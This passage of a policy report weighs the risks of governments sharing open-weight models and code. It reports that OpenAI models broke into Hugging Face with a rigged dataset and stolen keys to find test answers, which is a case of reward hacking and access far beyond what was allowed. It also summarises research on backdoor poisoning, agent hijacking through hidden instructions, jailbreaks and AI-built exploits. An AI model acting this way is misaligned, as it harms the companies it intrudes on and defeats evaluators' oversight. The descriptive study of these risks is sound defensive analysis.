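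Customers lost a leading model for almost three weeks, without notice, over a dispute they had no part in. An open-weight model on an agency's own computers would have kept running. The practical harm was probably limited, though, because few offices could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been on sale, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Open weights also protect a government agency from such orders less than they protect a private company, because the agency has to obey the government. If the White House told federal offices to stop using Chinese models, the benefits agency would have to switch off a sorter built on one. The government can act against closed suppliers too. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’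 order* (2026).

An agency can reduce the risk by testing a second model in advance, whether open or closed. A second closed model protects against trouble at one company but not against a government order that covers several, and in June the government was restricting new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. An open-weight model is the safer backup against such an order. How much quality the agency would lose by switching depends on the performance gap between open and closed models.

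### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, discovered an intruder in its systems. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models that were looking for the answers to a test. They had uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, then used stolen passwords and keys to move further into the company's network.

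Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team used AI models to reconstruct the incident from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The team first sent the log to closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours a job that would normally have taken days. None of the stolen passwords in the log left the company.

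Some later accounts overstate GLM-5.2's role. Kostanyan wrote that Hugging Face used it to deter the attack, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the company used it both to detect the breach and to respond. According to Hugging Face, a separate monitoring system raised the alarm, and GLM-5.2 analysed the log. The company also cautioned that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised choosing and checking a capable model that can run in-house before an emergency.

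This is stronger evidence for open weights than the June order is, because the closed models failed at a real and urgent task. The size of the performance gap also mattered, since a much weaker model might not have helped. In government tests, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on short cybersecurity tasks. But Hugging Face has expert staff and powerful computers that an ordinary government office lacks. Closed-model developers could also solve much of the problem by giving vetted security teams access with fewer filters, though those teams would still have to send the log outside their organization.

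Neither case involved one agency sharing a model with another. Hugging Face used weights that Z.ai had published, and a single agency can keep a downloaded model as a backup without sharing anything. Sharing would help agencies prepare, because if one had already tested GLM-5.2 or an American alternative and written down how to run it safely, others could have it ready much sooner.

### When many offices have the same flaw

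Kostanyan warns that relying on a few closed models is like planting one variety of corn everywhere, because a single disease can destroy the whole crop. A shared letter sorter carries the same risk. If the benefits agency's version wrongly files some appeals as complaints, people could miss their appeal deadlines at every agency that copied it.

The Senate's draft of the SHARE IT Act made the opposite case. When agencies write separate programs, a weakness in one can go unnoticed by the others, but when they share a program, they can all check it and benefit from the same correction. Both arguments are sound, because sharing makes it more likely that someone finds a flaw but also increases the damage the flaw can do before it is found.

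In the break-even rule, the expected harm H therefore rises with the number of reusers. Suppose each extra copy of the connecting code adds a 1 percent chance of $1 million in damage. That reduces each reuser's $250,000 saving by only $10,000, so a small risk of ordinary errors doesn't outweigh the benefit of sharing. But expected harm is an average, and it can obscure how bad the worst outcome would be. If five agencies' systems fail on the same morning, the agencies can't lend each other staff as they could if the failures came in different months.

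Each agency can limit the damage by testing the sorter on its own letters and keeping enough trained clerks to sort the urgent ones by hand for a week.

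## Experiments on what shared weights and code can leak or carry

The pensions agency can test the letter sorter on a few hundred of its own letters to learn how often the sorter misfiles them, but this test won't show whether the weights still contain pieces of the benefits agency's old letters or whether someone tampered with the training data. Both problems can arise even if the sorter never leaves government.

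### How researchers recover training text from weights

A model has memorised a passage if someone can reconstruct the passage from the weights. The usual test splits the passage in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether the model reproduces the second exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied a refined version of this test to 200 books and 14 models.

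A model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same opening can lead to different continuations. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculated the probability of the exact continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 correct tokens a 90 percent chance, the chance of producing all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token over 50 tokens. Ordinary prose that a model has never seen falls far below this threshold, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

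Someone who holds the weights can find this probability by running the passage through the model once, which gives the probability of every token, rather than by generating thousands of answers. An outsider with a copy can therefore check guesses about the training data with little compute and without anyone noticing.

For each book, the researchers tested a new passage every ten characters, or roughly 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. For 43 percent of the Harry Potter text, the model had at least an even chance of continuing a passage word for word. Cooper and colleagues got it to produce a near-perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from just the first few words of the first chapter. But it had memorised less than half a percent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, and about 0.6 percent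 of passages across the full collection of books.

As a check, they ran the test on books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. The threshold is therefore strict, and the results almost certainly understate how much the models had memorised. Longer openings also revealed passages that shorter ones had missed.

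### What this means for citizens' letters

A model sees parts of *Harry Potter* many times in training because they appear all over the web. Most letters to a benefits agency exist only once, which makes them less exposed in that respect. But fine-tuning often goes through the same data several times, and the claimants who write most often are probably the most exposed, because they may repeat the same name, illness and account number in each letter.

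The risk also depends on the model's size and purpose. Llama 3.1 8B memorised much less than the 70B version. A model trained to draft replies is probably riskier to share than one trained only to sort letters into categories, because its training involves writing out personal details, whereas sorting requires learning less of a letter's wording.

The book results also show why an average is a poor test of privacy. An agency that tested random passages might find that its model could reproduce 0.6 percent of them and conclude that the risk was small, even if that 0.6 percent included one person's entire file. The agency should look for the worst result for any individual.

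The 0.1 percent threshold also suits 50 tokens of prose better than a bank account number. A random guess at an eight-digit number has one chance in 100 million of being right. A model that assigned the correct number a probability of 0.1 percent would improve those odds by a factor of 100,000, so short secrets need a much lower threshold.

A downloaded model may already contain memorised text. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised most of a book may legally count as a copy of it, and that courts could order an infringing model destroyed. Such an order would cause problems for an agency that had built its sorter on the model, and for any other agencies that had copied the sorter. The law is unsettled, though, and the two American rulings that Cooper and colleagues cite held that training a language model can be fair use, with significant limits.

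### Defences against leakage and their costs

The most obvious defence is to remove names, addresses and account numbers before training. Software can find most of these, but it may miss a phrase like "the only vet in town, who had a stroke in March", which identifies someone without a name. Having clerks check every letter is slow. Removing too much also makes the sorter worse, because a hospital's name, for example, is a good clue that a letter contains medical evidence.

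Differential privacy is a training method that limits each letter's influence on the weights and adds random noise, so that the finished model would be almost the same if any one letter were left out. The noise reduces accuracy, probably most for rare kinds of letters, because the model has few examples to learn from. The privacy guarantee is also weaker for someone who sent several letters, unless the agency treats them all as one record.

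The agency can test the finished model by copying the book experiment. It would compare the probabilities the model assigns to personal details in the old letters and to similar details in letters that arrived after training. If the old details are consistently more probable, the model has memorised some of them. The agency could also plant invented letters with fake account numbers in the training data and check whether the model can complete the numbers.

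Cooper and colleagues needed 394 days of computing on a single AI chip for just over 3,000 experiments, or about three hours each. An archive of 100,000 letters, each 2,000 characters long, is about 740 times as long as *The Great Gatsby*. At three hours per book, a full test would take one chip about three months, or ten chips nine days. This estimate is very rough because the books and models varied in size. The agency could test a sample of letters more quickly, and the sample should include letters from the most frequent writers.

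Removing obvious identifiers and then testing is probably enough for a small sorting model shared with one other agency. A model that drafts replies needs stronger protection.

### How a few hundred documents can create a backdoor

Leakage exposes the people in the training data, while tampering with that data, known as poisoning, threatens whoever later uses the model. An attacker adds examples that teach the model to behave differently when its input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. The model behaves normally without the trigger, which keeps this backdoor hidden.

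*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

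With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made little difference. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 percent. One earlier study had assumed that an attacker would need 0.1 percent, about 600 times as much text.

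Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. When they trained another poisoned model further on clean data, its backdoor weakened only slowly.

The figure of 250 doesn't carry over directly to other models and attacks, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. But the experiments undermine the idea that a huge training set protects a model by dilution.

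For the letter sorter, poisoned data could come from the original developer, whose data the benefits agency can't inspect, or from the letters themselves, which members of the public write. Someone who sent a few hundred genuinely urgent letters, all containing the same odd phrase, might teach the sorter to treat that phrase as a sign of urgency, even if the clerks labelled every letter correctly.

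### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing suspect training data with ordinary data can make a model more likely to pick up a hidden behavior. An agency that mixed a doubtful set of letters with its own could therefore make the set less safe. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, never answered in German after training on them alone. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, it answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

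The likely explanation is that the clean lists separate the name Michael from the task of listing numbers. In the poisoned data, the two always appear together, so either could predict German, and training tends to link German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better predictor.

Lists of numbers can pass a preference for German between models only because both started from the same weights. The contrast effect doesn't depend on shared starting weights, and it also appeared in a simple classifier of handwritten digits and in a model that learned to write like a person from the 19th century. In a more worrying test, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks under an instruction to care only about passing the grading. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent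 of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. When four-fifths of the training data was clean, the rate rose to 15.7 percent.

This seems to conflict with the finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. But in their fine-tuning tests, Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with a similar request that lacked the trigger and was refused. Their data already contained examples both with and without the trigger, which may be why adding more clean data changed little.

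If the pensions agency trains a trial model on the benefits agency's old letters alone and finds nothing wrong, training on both agencies' letters could still create a backdoor, so it needs to test the model it trains on the combined set. The warning applies less directly to shared weights, because Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned data in a single round of training. They didn't show that later training on clean data would strengthen a backdoor already in a model.

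### Agents that follow a stranger's instructions

A model can also be unsafe even if no one has tampered with it. CAISI calls an attack "agent hijacking" when it hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a website. If the benefits agency's system could send replies as well as sort letters, an attacker might write a letter instructing it to forward other people's files.

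In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' passwords. When testers used a common trick to get around refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did, which would matter more in a tool that writes to the public than in one that sorts letters.

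The US commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates", but CAISI's July 2026 results were much better for a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. Against new attacks tailored to each model, it held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' outer safeguards switched on, which may account for part of the difference. An agency running GLM-5.2 would have to build such safeguards itself.

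The 2025 results are therefore a good reason to test an open-weight model before letting it act on its own, but they are weak evidence of how newer Chinese models will behave.

### What a receiving agency can check

The pensions agency can check some of these risks itself, but for others it has to rely on the benefits agency or the original developer.

| Risk | What the pensions agency can check | What it can't rule out |
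|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file on the way | Whether its copy is identical to the benefits agency's | Faults in the benefits agency's copy |
| Ordinary mistakes | Accuracy on its own sorted letters | Mistakes on kinds of letters missing from the test |
| Memorised letters | The benefits agency's test results | Leaks that a better test would find |
| Backdoor from the fine-tuning | The old letters and labels, if it may see them | Patterns too subtle to notice |
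| Backdoor in the original model | Behaviour with triggers it thinks of trying | Any other trigger |
| Hijacking | Resistance to known attacks | New attacks designed for this model |

Backdoors are the hardest to rule out because the number of possible triggers is enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and a million made-up letters of 300 words each would cover at most 0.00024 percent of them. Normal test results are therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, as Souly and colleagues also point out.

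Limiting what a faulty model could do is more practical. If the sorter can only choose one of six categories, a backdoor or hijacking can make it misfile a letter but can't make it send the letter to anyone. Clerks can catch some misfiled letters by checking a random sample each week. An agent that can search records, send emails and change payments needs much tighter controls, however well it did in testing. The risk in sharing a model depends at least as much on what the model is allowed to do as on who trained it.

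### Attacks built from published security fixes

Shared code carries different risks, because a flaw in it can let an attacker into an agency's systems. When a project publishes the code for a security fix, attackers can also see where the flaw is. Users remain exposed until they receive the update, and this period is called the patch gap.

Turning a security fix into a working attack used to take considerable time and expertise. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index at the time. It built a working attack on each of the six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each attack could read files on the computer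 of anyone who visited a malicious web page.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each one, and its fastest attempt took 12. But the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay some of that too, though only once.

Published fixes alone were also not enough to attack the most recent versions. Those attacks needed a second, undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost around another $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a newer model or better instructions might succeed.

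Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and the researchers think even that may be too slow. An agency that installs updates once a month would be exposed for much longer. If five agencies copied the benefits agency's connecting code and the benefits agency later published a fix, each copy would stay vulnerable until the agency using it installed the fix.

### Proofs that a program cannot crash

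AI can also help defenders remove flaws before anyone exploits them. Programmers often look for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. This finds many flaws but can't cover every input. A mathematical proof can, but writing one for real software used to take experts years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, ready-made components that programmers build into their software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic turned existing fuzzing tests into precise mathematical statements for Claude to prove. A separate program, Rocq, checked every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239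 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It also uncovered hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents.

The proofs show that none of the 239 test programs built from the libraries can crash, misuse memory or fail a built-in check on any input under 64 megabytes, a limit far larger than a typical scanned letter. But they assume that each program runs as a single sequence of steps on a RISC-V chip, and most office computers use other chips. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still have other bugs. Where Claude had to correct a library first, the proof covers only the corrected version, which users still have to install.

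A proof also establishes only the properties someone chose to specify. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs. A proof that the letter-scanning code never crashes wouldn't show that it files letters in the right place, or that the model it uses has no backdoor.

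### Whether publishing code now favours attackers or defenders

Anthropic argues that most security tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers. Fuzzing helped attackers find flaws at first, but later became routine for protecting important open-source software. AI may follow the same course, but attackers can do a lot of damage in the meantime. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in disclosures to take a long time to level off.

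Defenders can move first only if they use AI tools to check their code before publishing it. The benefits agency could have an AI model search its code for flaws, fix them and then publish the code, so that attackers with the same model would find less. If the agency publishes first and waits for volunteers to report problems, attackers can start searching at the same time as the volunteers, and an attacker needs only one usable flaw.

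Secrecy protects code less than it used to when people install the program on their own computers. According to Ament and colleagues, AI is getting better at turning finished programs back into readable code, and Anthropic has shown that Claude Mythos can find security fixes in Windows this way. But the letter sorter's connecting code runs only on the agency's servers, so outsiders have no copy to decode, and keeping it private still gives some protection.

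Publishing code probably helps defenders more than attackers when many organisations use it and someone is paid to maintain it, as with the libraries in Anthropic's project. Obscure code that nobody has time to fix is probably more useful to attackers once it is published. Few outsiders would volunteer to review a benefits agency's letter-scanning program, for example, but AI has made it much easier for an attacker to search it for flaws. Sharing such code only within government gives other agencies most of the benefit without making it public.

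Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to distribute them. The benefits agency could send a fix to every agency that uses its code and give them a few days to install it before publishing it. This protects only the users the agency knows about, not others who have downloaded the public code.

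## Evidence on misuse once weights are public

After releasing a closed model, its developer can respond to misuse by monitoring and filtering suspicious requests, banning users, strengthening safeguards or withdrawing the model. UK AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can run copies on private computers. The developer can still protect its own hosted service, but criminals don't need to use it.

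A model with published weights keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals by fine-tuning. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, with and without their safeguards. The difference in dangerous biochemical and hacking ability grew with model size, probably because small models have little dangerous knowledge for refusals to block.

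### How readily recent models help

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for medicine or weapons. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

CAISI got more mixed results from the same open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around refusals. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software. The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to how a request is worded, since an attacker can leave out the malicious purpose. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive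 biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

Safeguards on newer open-weight models were no stricter. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison should be read with some caution. But Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that the British institute also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks it was given.

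These refusal rates mostly show how easily a careless or unskilled person could misuse a model. A determined attacker can remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum. The nonprofit FAR.AI also found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", tricks that work on many kinds of harmful request, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can correct those models for every user.

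### What a release adds

A criminal who downloads a new model may already have another model, a search engine or a skilled accomplice that would do as well. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would have happened anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term is hard to estimate because it includes misuse of closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary tools.

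OpenAI tried to estimate the marginal risk of gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as good as possible at hacking and dangerous biology, as an attacker might. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of open-weight models that were already public. OpenAI stood to benefit from that result, but the method was sensible because it tested the model an attacker could make as well as the one OpenAI planned to publish.

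Marginal risk also depends on how soon another developer would publish a similar model. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026, and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's on 4 November. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is at least as good at hacking, which seems likely, withholding GLM-5.3 would have delayed attackers by about ten weeks. The marginal harm of releasing GLM-5.3 is mostly the extra damage attackers could do in those weeks.

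The lag between open-weight and closed models also matters, because it gives defenders time to find the same flaws first using better models. If the lag is three months instead of ten, many of those flaws are probably still there when the open-weight model is released.

Assessing releases one at a time can understate their combined harm, though. Suppose five developers each expect a competitor to publish a similar model within weeks. Each can reasonably conclude that its own release adds little risk, yet attackers get the model much sooner than if all five had waited. A government considering a rule for all developers should therefore estimate the effect of the whole rule, rather than assess each release on the assumption that the others would go ahead.

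### Misuse outside the laboratory

Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that Chinese state-affiliated hackers more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and writing malicious software. TeamT5 said DeepSeek's models were popular with the country's hackers because they performed well and were easy to customise. But TeamT5 couldn't always identify which model the hackers had used, and they might have increased their attacks anyway. Also in August 2026, researchers at the security firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

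The release of GLM-5.3 tested some of the more alarming predictions. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Claude Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level of ability, and argued in October that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. Lambert also wrote that even publishing Mythos itself in April would have accelerated existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk.

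The wave of critical flaws disclosed later in October made Lambert nervous about this argument but did not overturn it. The disclosures are weak evidence either way, because defenders also disclose flaws and a disclosure doesn't show which model, if any, helped find the flaw. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. For example, a criminal using the Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 built in Ament and colleagues' experiments would still have to get people to visit a malicious page. The evidence so far suggests that open-weight models are making attacks cheaper and more frequent, but it doesn't show the collapse some people feared.

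### Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

UK AISI argues that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that some time in 2027, open-weight models will match the best closed models of late 2026.

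Defenders had such a period in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Less than five months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. GLM-5.3 wasn't a full equivalent, at least by Z.ai's own tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.

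After defenders find a flaw, they have to confirm it and then write and distribute a fix that doesn't break anything else, which users then have to install. Suppose defenders need one month to get access to a new closed model, two months to find and fix the worst flaws, and two more for most users to install the fixes.

| Lag | When attackers get a similar open-weight model |
|---|---|
| 7 months | Two months after most users are protected |
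| 5 months | Just as most users become protected |
| 4 months | One month before most users are protected |
| 2 months | One month before the fixes are ready |

The durations are only illustrative. But if defenders work at the same speed, losing a month of lag costs them a month of protection.

Defenders also have to repeat this work because programmers keep adding and changing code. Months after Mythos Preview searched Firefox for flaws, GLM-5.3 could still attack new versions of the browser.

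Some defenders also get less time than the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests. After the US government's June order, access to Mythos 5 was restored only to approved American organisations, so a foreign hospital could not use it to check its systems. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 but delayed the public weights by only two weeks. The company says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Many of the fixes may not reach users until after the weights are public.

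Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. A single fix can protect everyone who installs it, but organisations with old systems and few technical staff may install it late or never.

A benefits agency can do a lot to protect itself without access to a leading model. It can install updates faster, retire software that nobody maintains, keep backups that an intruder can't reach and watch its network for unusual activity. These measures may help more than the laboratory results suggest. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on the British institute's simulated networks cost about $42 each, but those networks had no human defenders.

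### A biology trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability entirely on computers. Making a biological weapon takes equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, so a model that answers biology questions well may be much less help in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory to test whether language models help novices with biology tasks. In summer 2025 they assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Both groups attempted tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus.

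Four people in the group with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the other group, a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent without AI, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times.

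The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that the models had no effect, because so few people finished and the plausible range of effects includes more than a doubling. It also didn't test trained biologists, who might gain more from a model's advice because they already have the practical skills.

With a lag of three to ten months, open-weight models would have matched the best mid-2025 models between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The trial's result is therefore reassuring about open-weight models from that period, but much less so about those published in late 2026. A new trial with current models would be more useful than further argument about this one.

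### Removing dangerous material before training

Before publishing weights, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the most dangerous material. Teaching the model that missing knowledge later should take more data and work than removing its refusals, which retraining can do fairly easily.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They used automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats from some models' training data, then compared those models with one trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models scored much lower on tests of knowledge about biological threats and matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

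The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand. This is the best evidence that a safeguard can keep working after weights are released, at least for a while. Someone with enough suitable text and computing power could presumably still train a model on what was filtered out.

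Another weakness of filtering is that filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in a prompt. A model connected to a search engine might therefore recover much of what the filter removed, if the information is public. Filtering is most useful when the dangerous material is rare or hard to find.

OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology text from the training data for gpt-oss, so the method is practical for larger models. Hacking is harder to filter out because it relies on the same programming skills that make a model useful. Since *Deep Ignorance* appeared, Z.ai has had GLM-5.3 practise finding software flaws. The model also got better at exploiting them, more than doubling GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had not intended such a large increase. Removing text from the training data would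 do little to stop a model from learning a skill through practice.

UK AISI concludes that no current method guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, to be paid only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety. Resistance to retraining would be a suitable standard, because the government could test it before paying.

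### Legal options for restricting release

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open-weight models at the time. It advised the government to monitor them instead, gather evidence on their risks, and be ready to act if those risks grew. That was reasonable given what models could do in 2024. But open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so the government may have little time to act after it notices a dangerous capability in closed models. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of leading models does not yet cover open-weight ones.

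Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems "are not inherently less secure" than closed ones because anyone can examine them. It accepts that open-weight systems lack guardrails but adds that guardrails can also block defenders, as Hugging Face found during its July breach. Both points are sound, but they mostly concern the security of people who use the model. Outside scrutiny does little to stop a criminal from using a secure model against someone else. The article appeared four days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so it could not cover the later evidence.

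Export controls are hard to apply to AI models. The June order on Anthropic's models relied on them, but Harvard Law Review notes that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Publishing weights looks more like an export, since the file itself can leave the country. But Tech Policy Press explains that open weights have so far not been subject to export licensing because nobody can contain them after publication.

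A licence requirement could still apply before publication, while the developer has the only copies. Just Security objects that this would end open access, because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights. It also objects that export controls do little about domestic misuse, and recommends judging models individually.

A ban would have similar problems. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask in *Where the Weight Lies* (Lawfare, 2026) whether a government could implement one at all. A US ban on publication could stop American developers, but Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. A ban on using those models would bind law-abiding companies and agencies more than criminals. Either ban might also be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle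 considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

| Option | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor models | Early warning of dangerous abilities | Little time to act when the lag is short |
| Require testing and safeguards before release | Stop or delay careless releases | Hard to enforce on foreign developers |
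| Require an export licence to publish | Stop a first release by an American developer | Ends open access to the models it covers |
| Ban use of certain models | Keep them out of agencies and companies | Criminals can ignore it |

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. This seems the most defensible approach for the few models that would clearly let attackers do more. Testing before release costs little compared with training such a model, and it is the developer's last chance to decide against releasing it. The rule would need Chinese cooperation to cover the strongest models, and it would be hard to justify for small models that add nothing to what people can already download.

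### What a government could safely publish

Publishing the fine-tuned weights of the benefits agency's letter sorter would add almost nothing to the risk of misuse, because a criminal who wanted a general model would download the original. Claimants' privacy is still a good reason not to publish them.

Publishing a model trained on intrusion data, however, could create a large marginal risk. If a security agency fine-tuned an open-weight model on records of its own test attacks against government networks, the result might outperform every public model at breaking into government systems, because no outside developer has the same data. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 entirely by further training GLM-5.2, which shows how much such training could matter. The same concern applies to a model trained on weapons research. M-25-21's security exception would allow the agency to withhold either model.

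Sharing the model only inside government is a sensible compromise. Other agencies could use it to test their own networks, and criminals would not get it unless someone stole or leaked a copy. But a stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one, and if the thief kept the theft secret, defenders wouldn't know to prepare.

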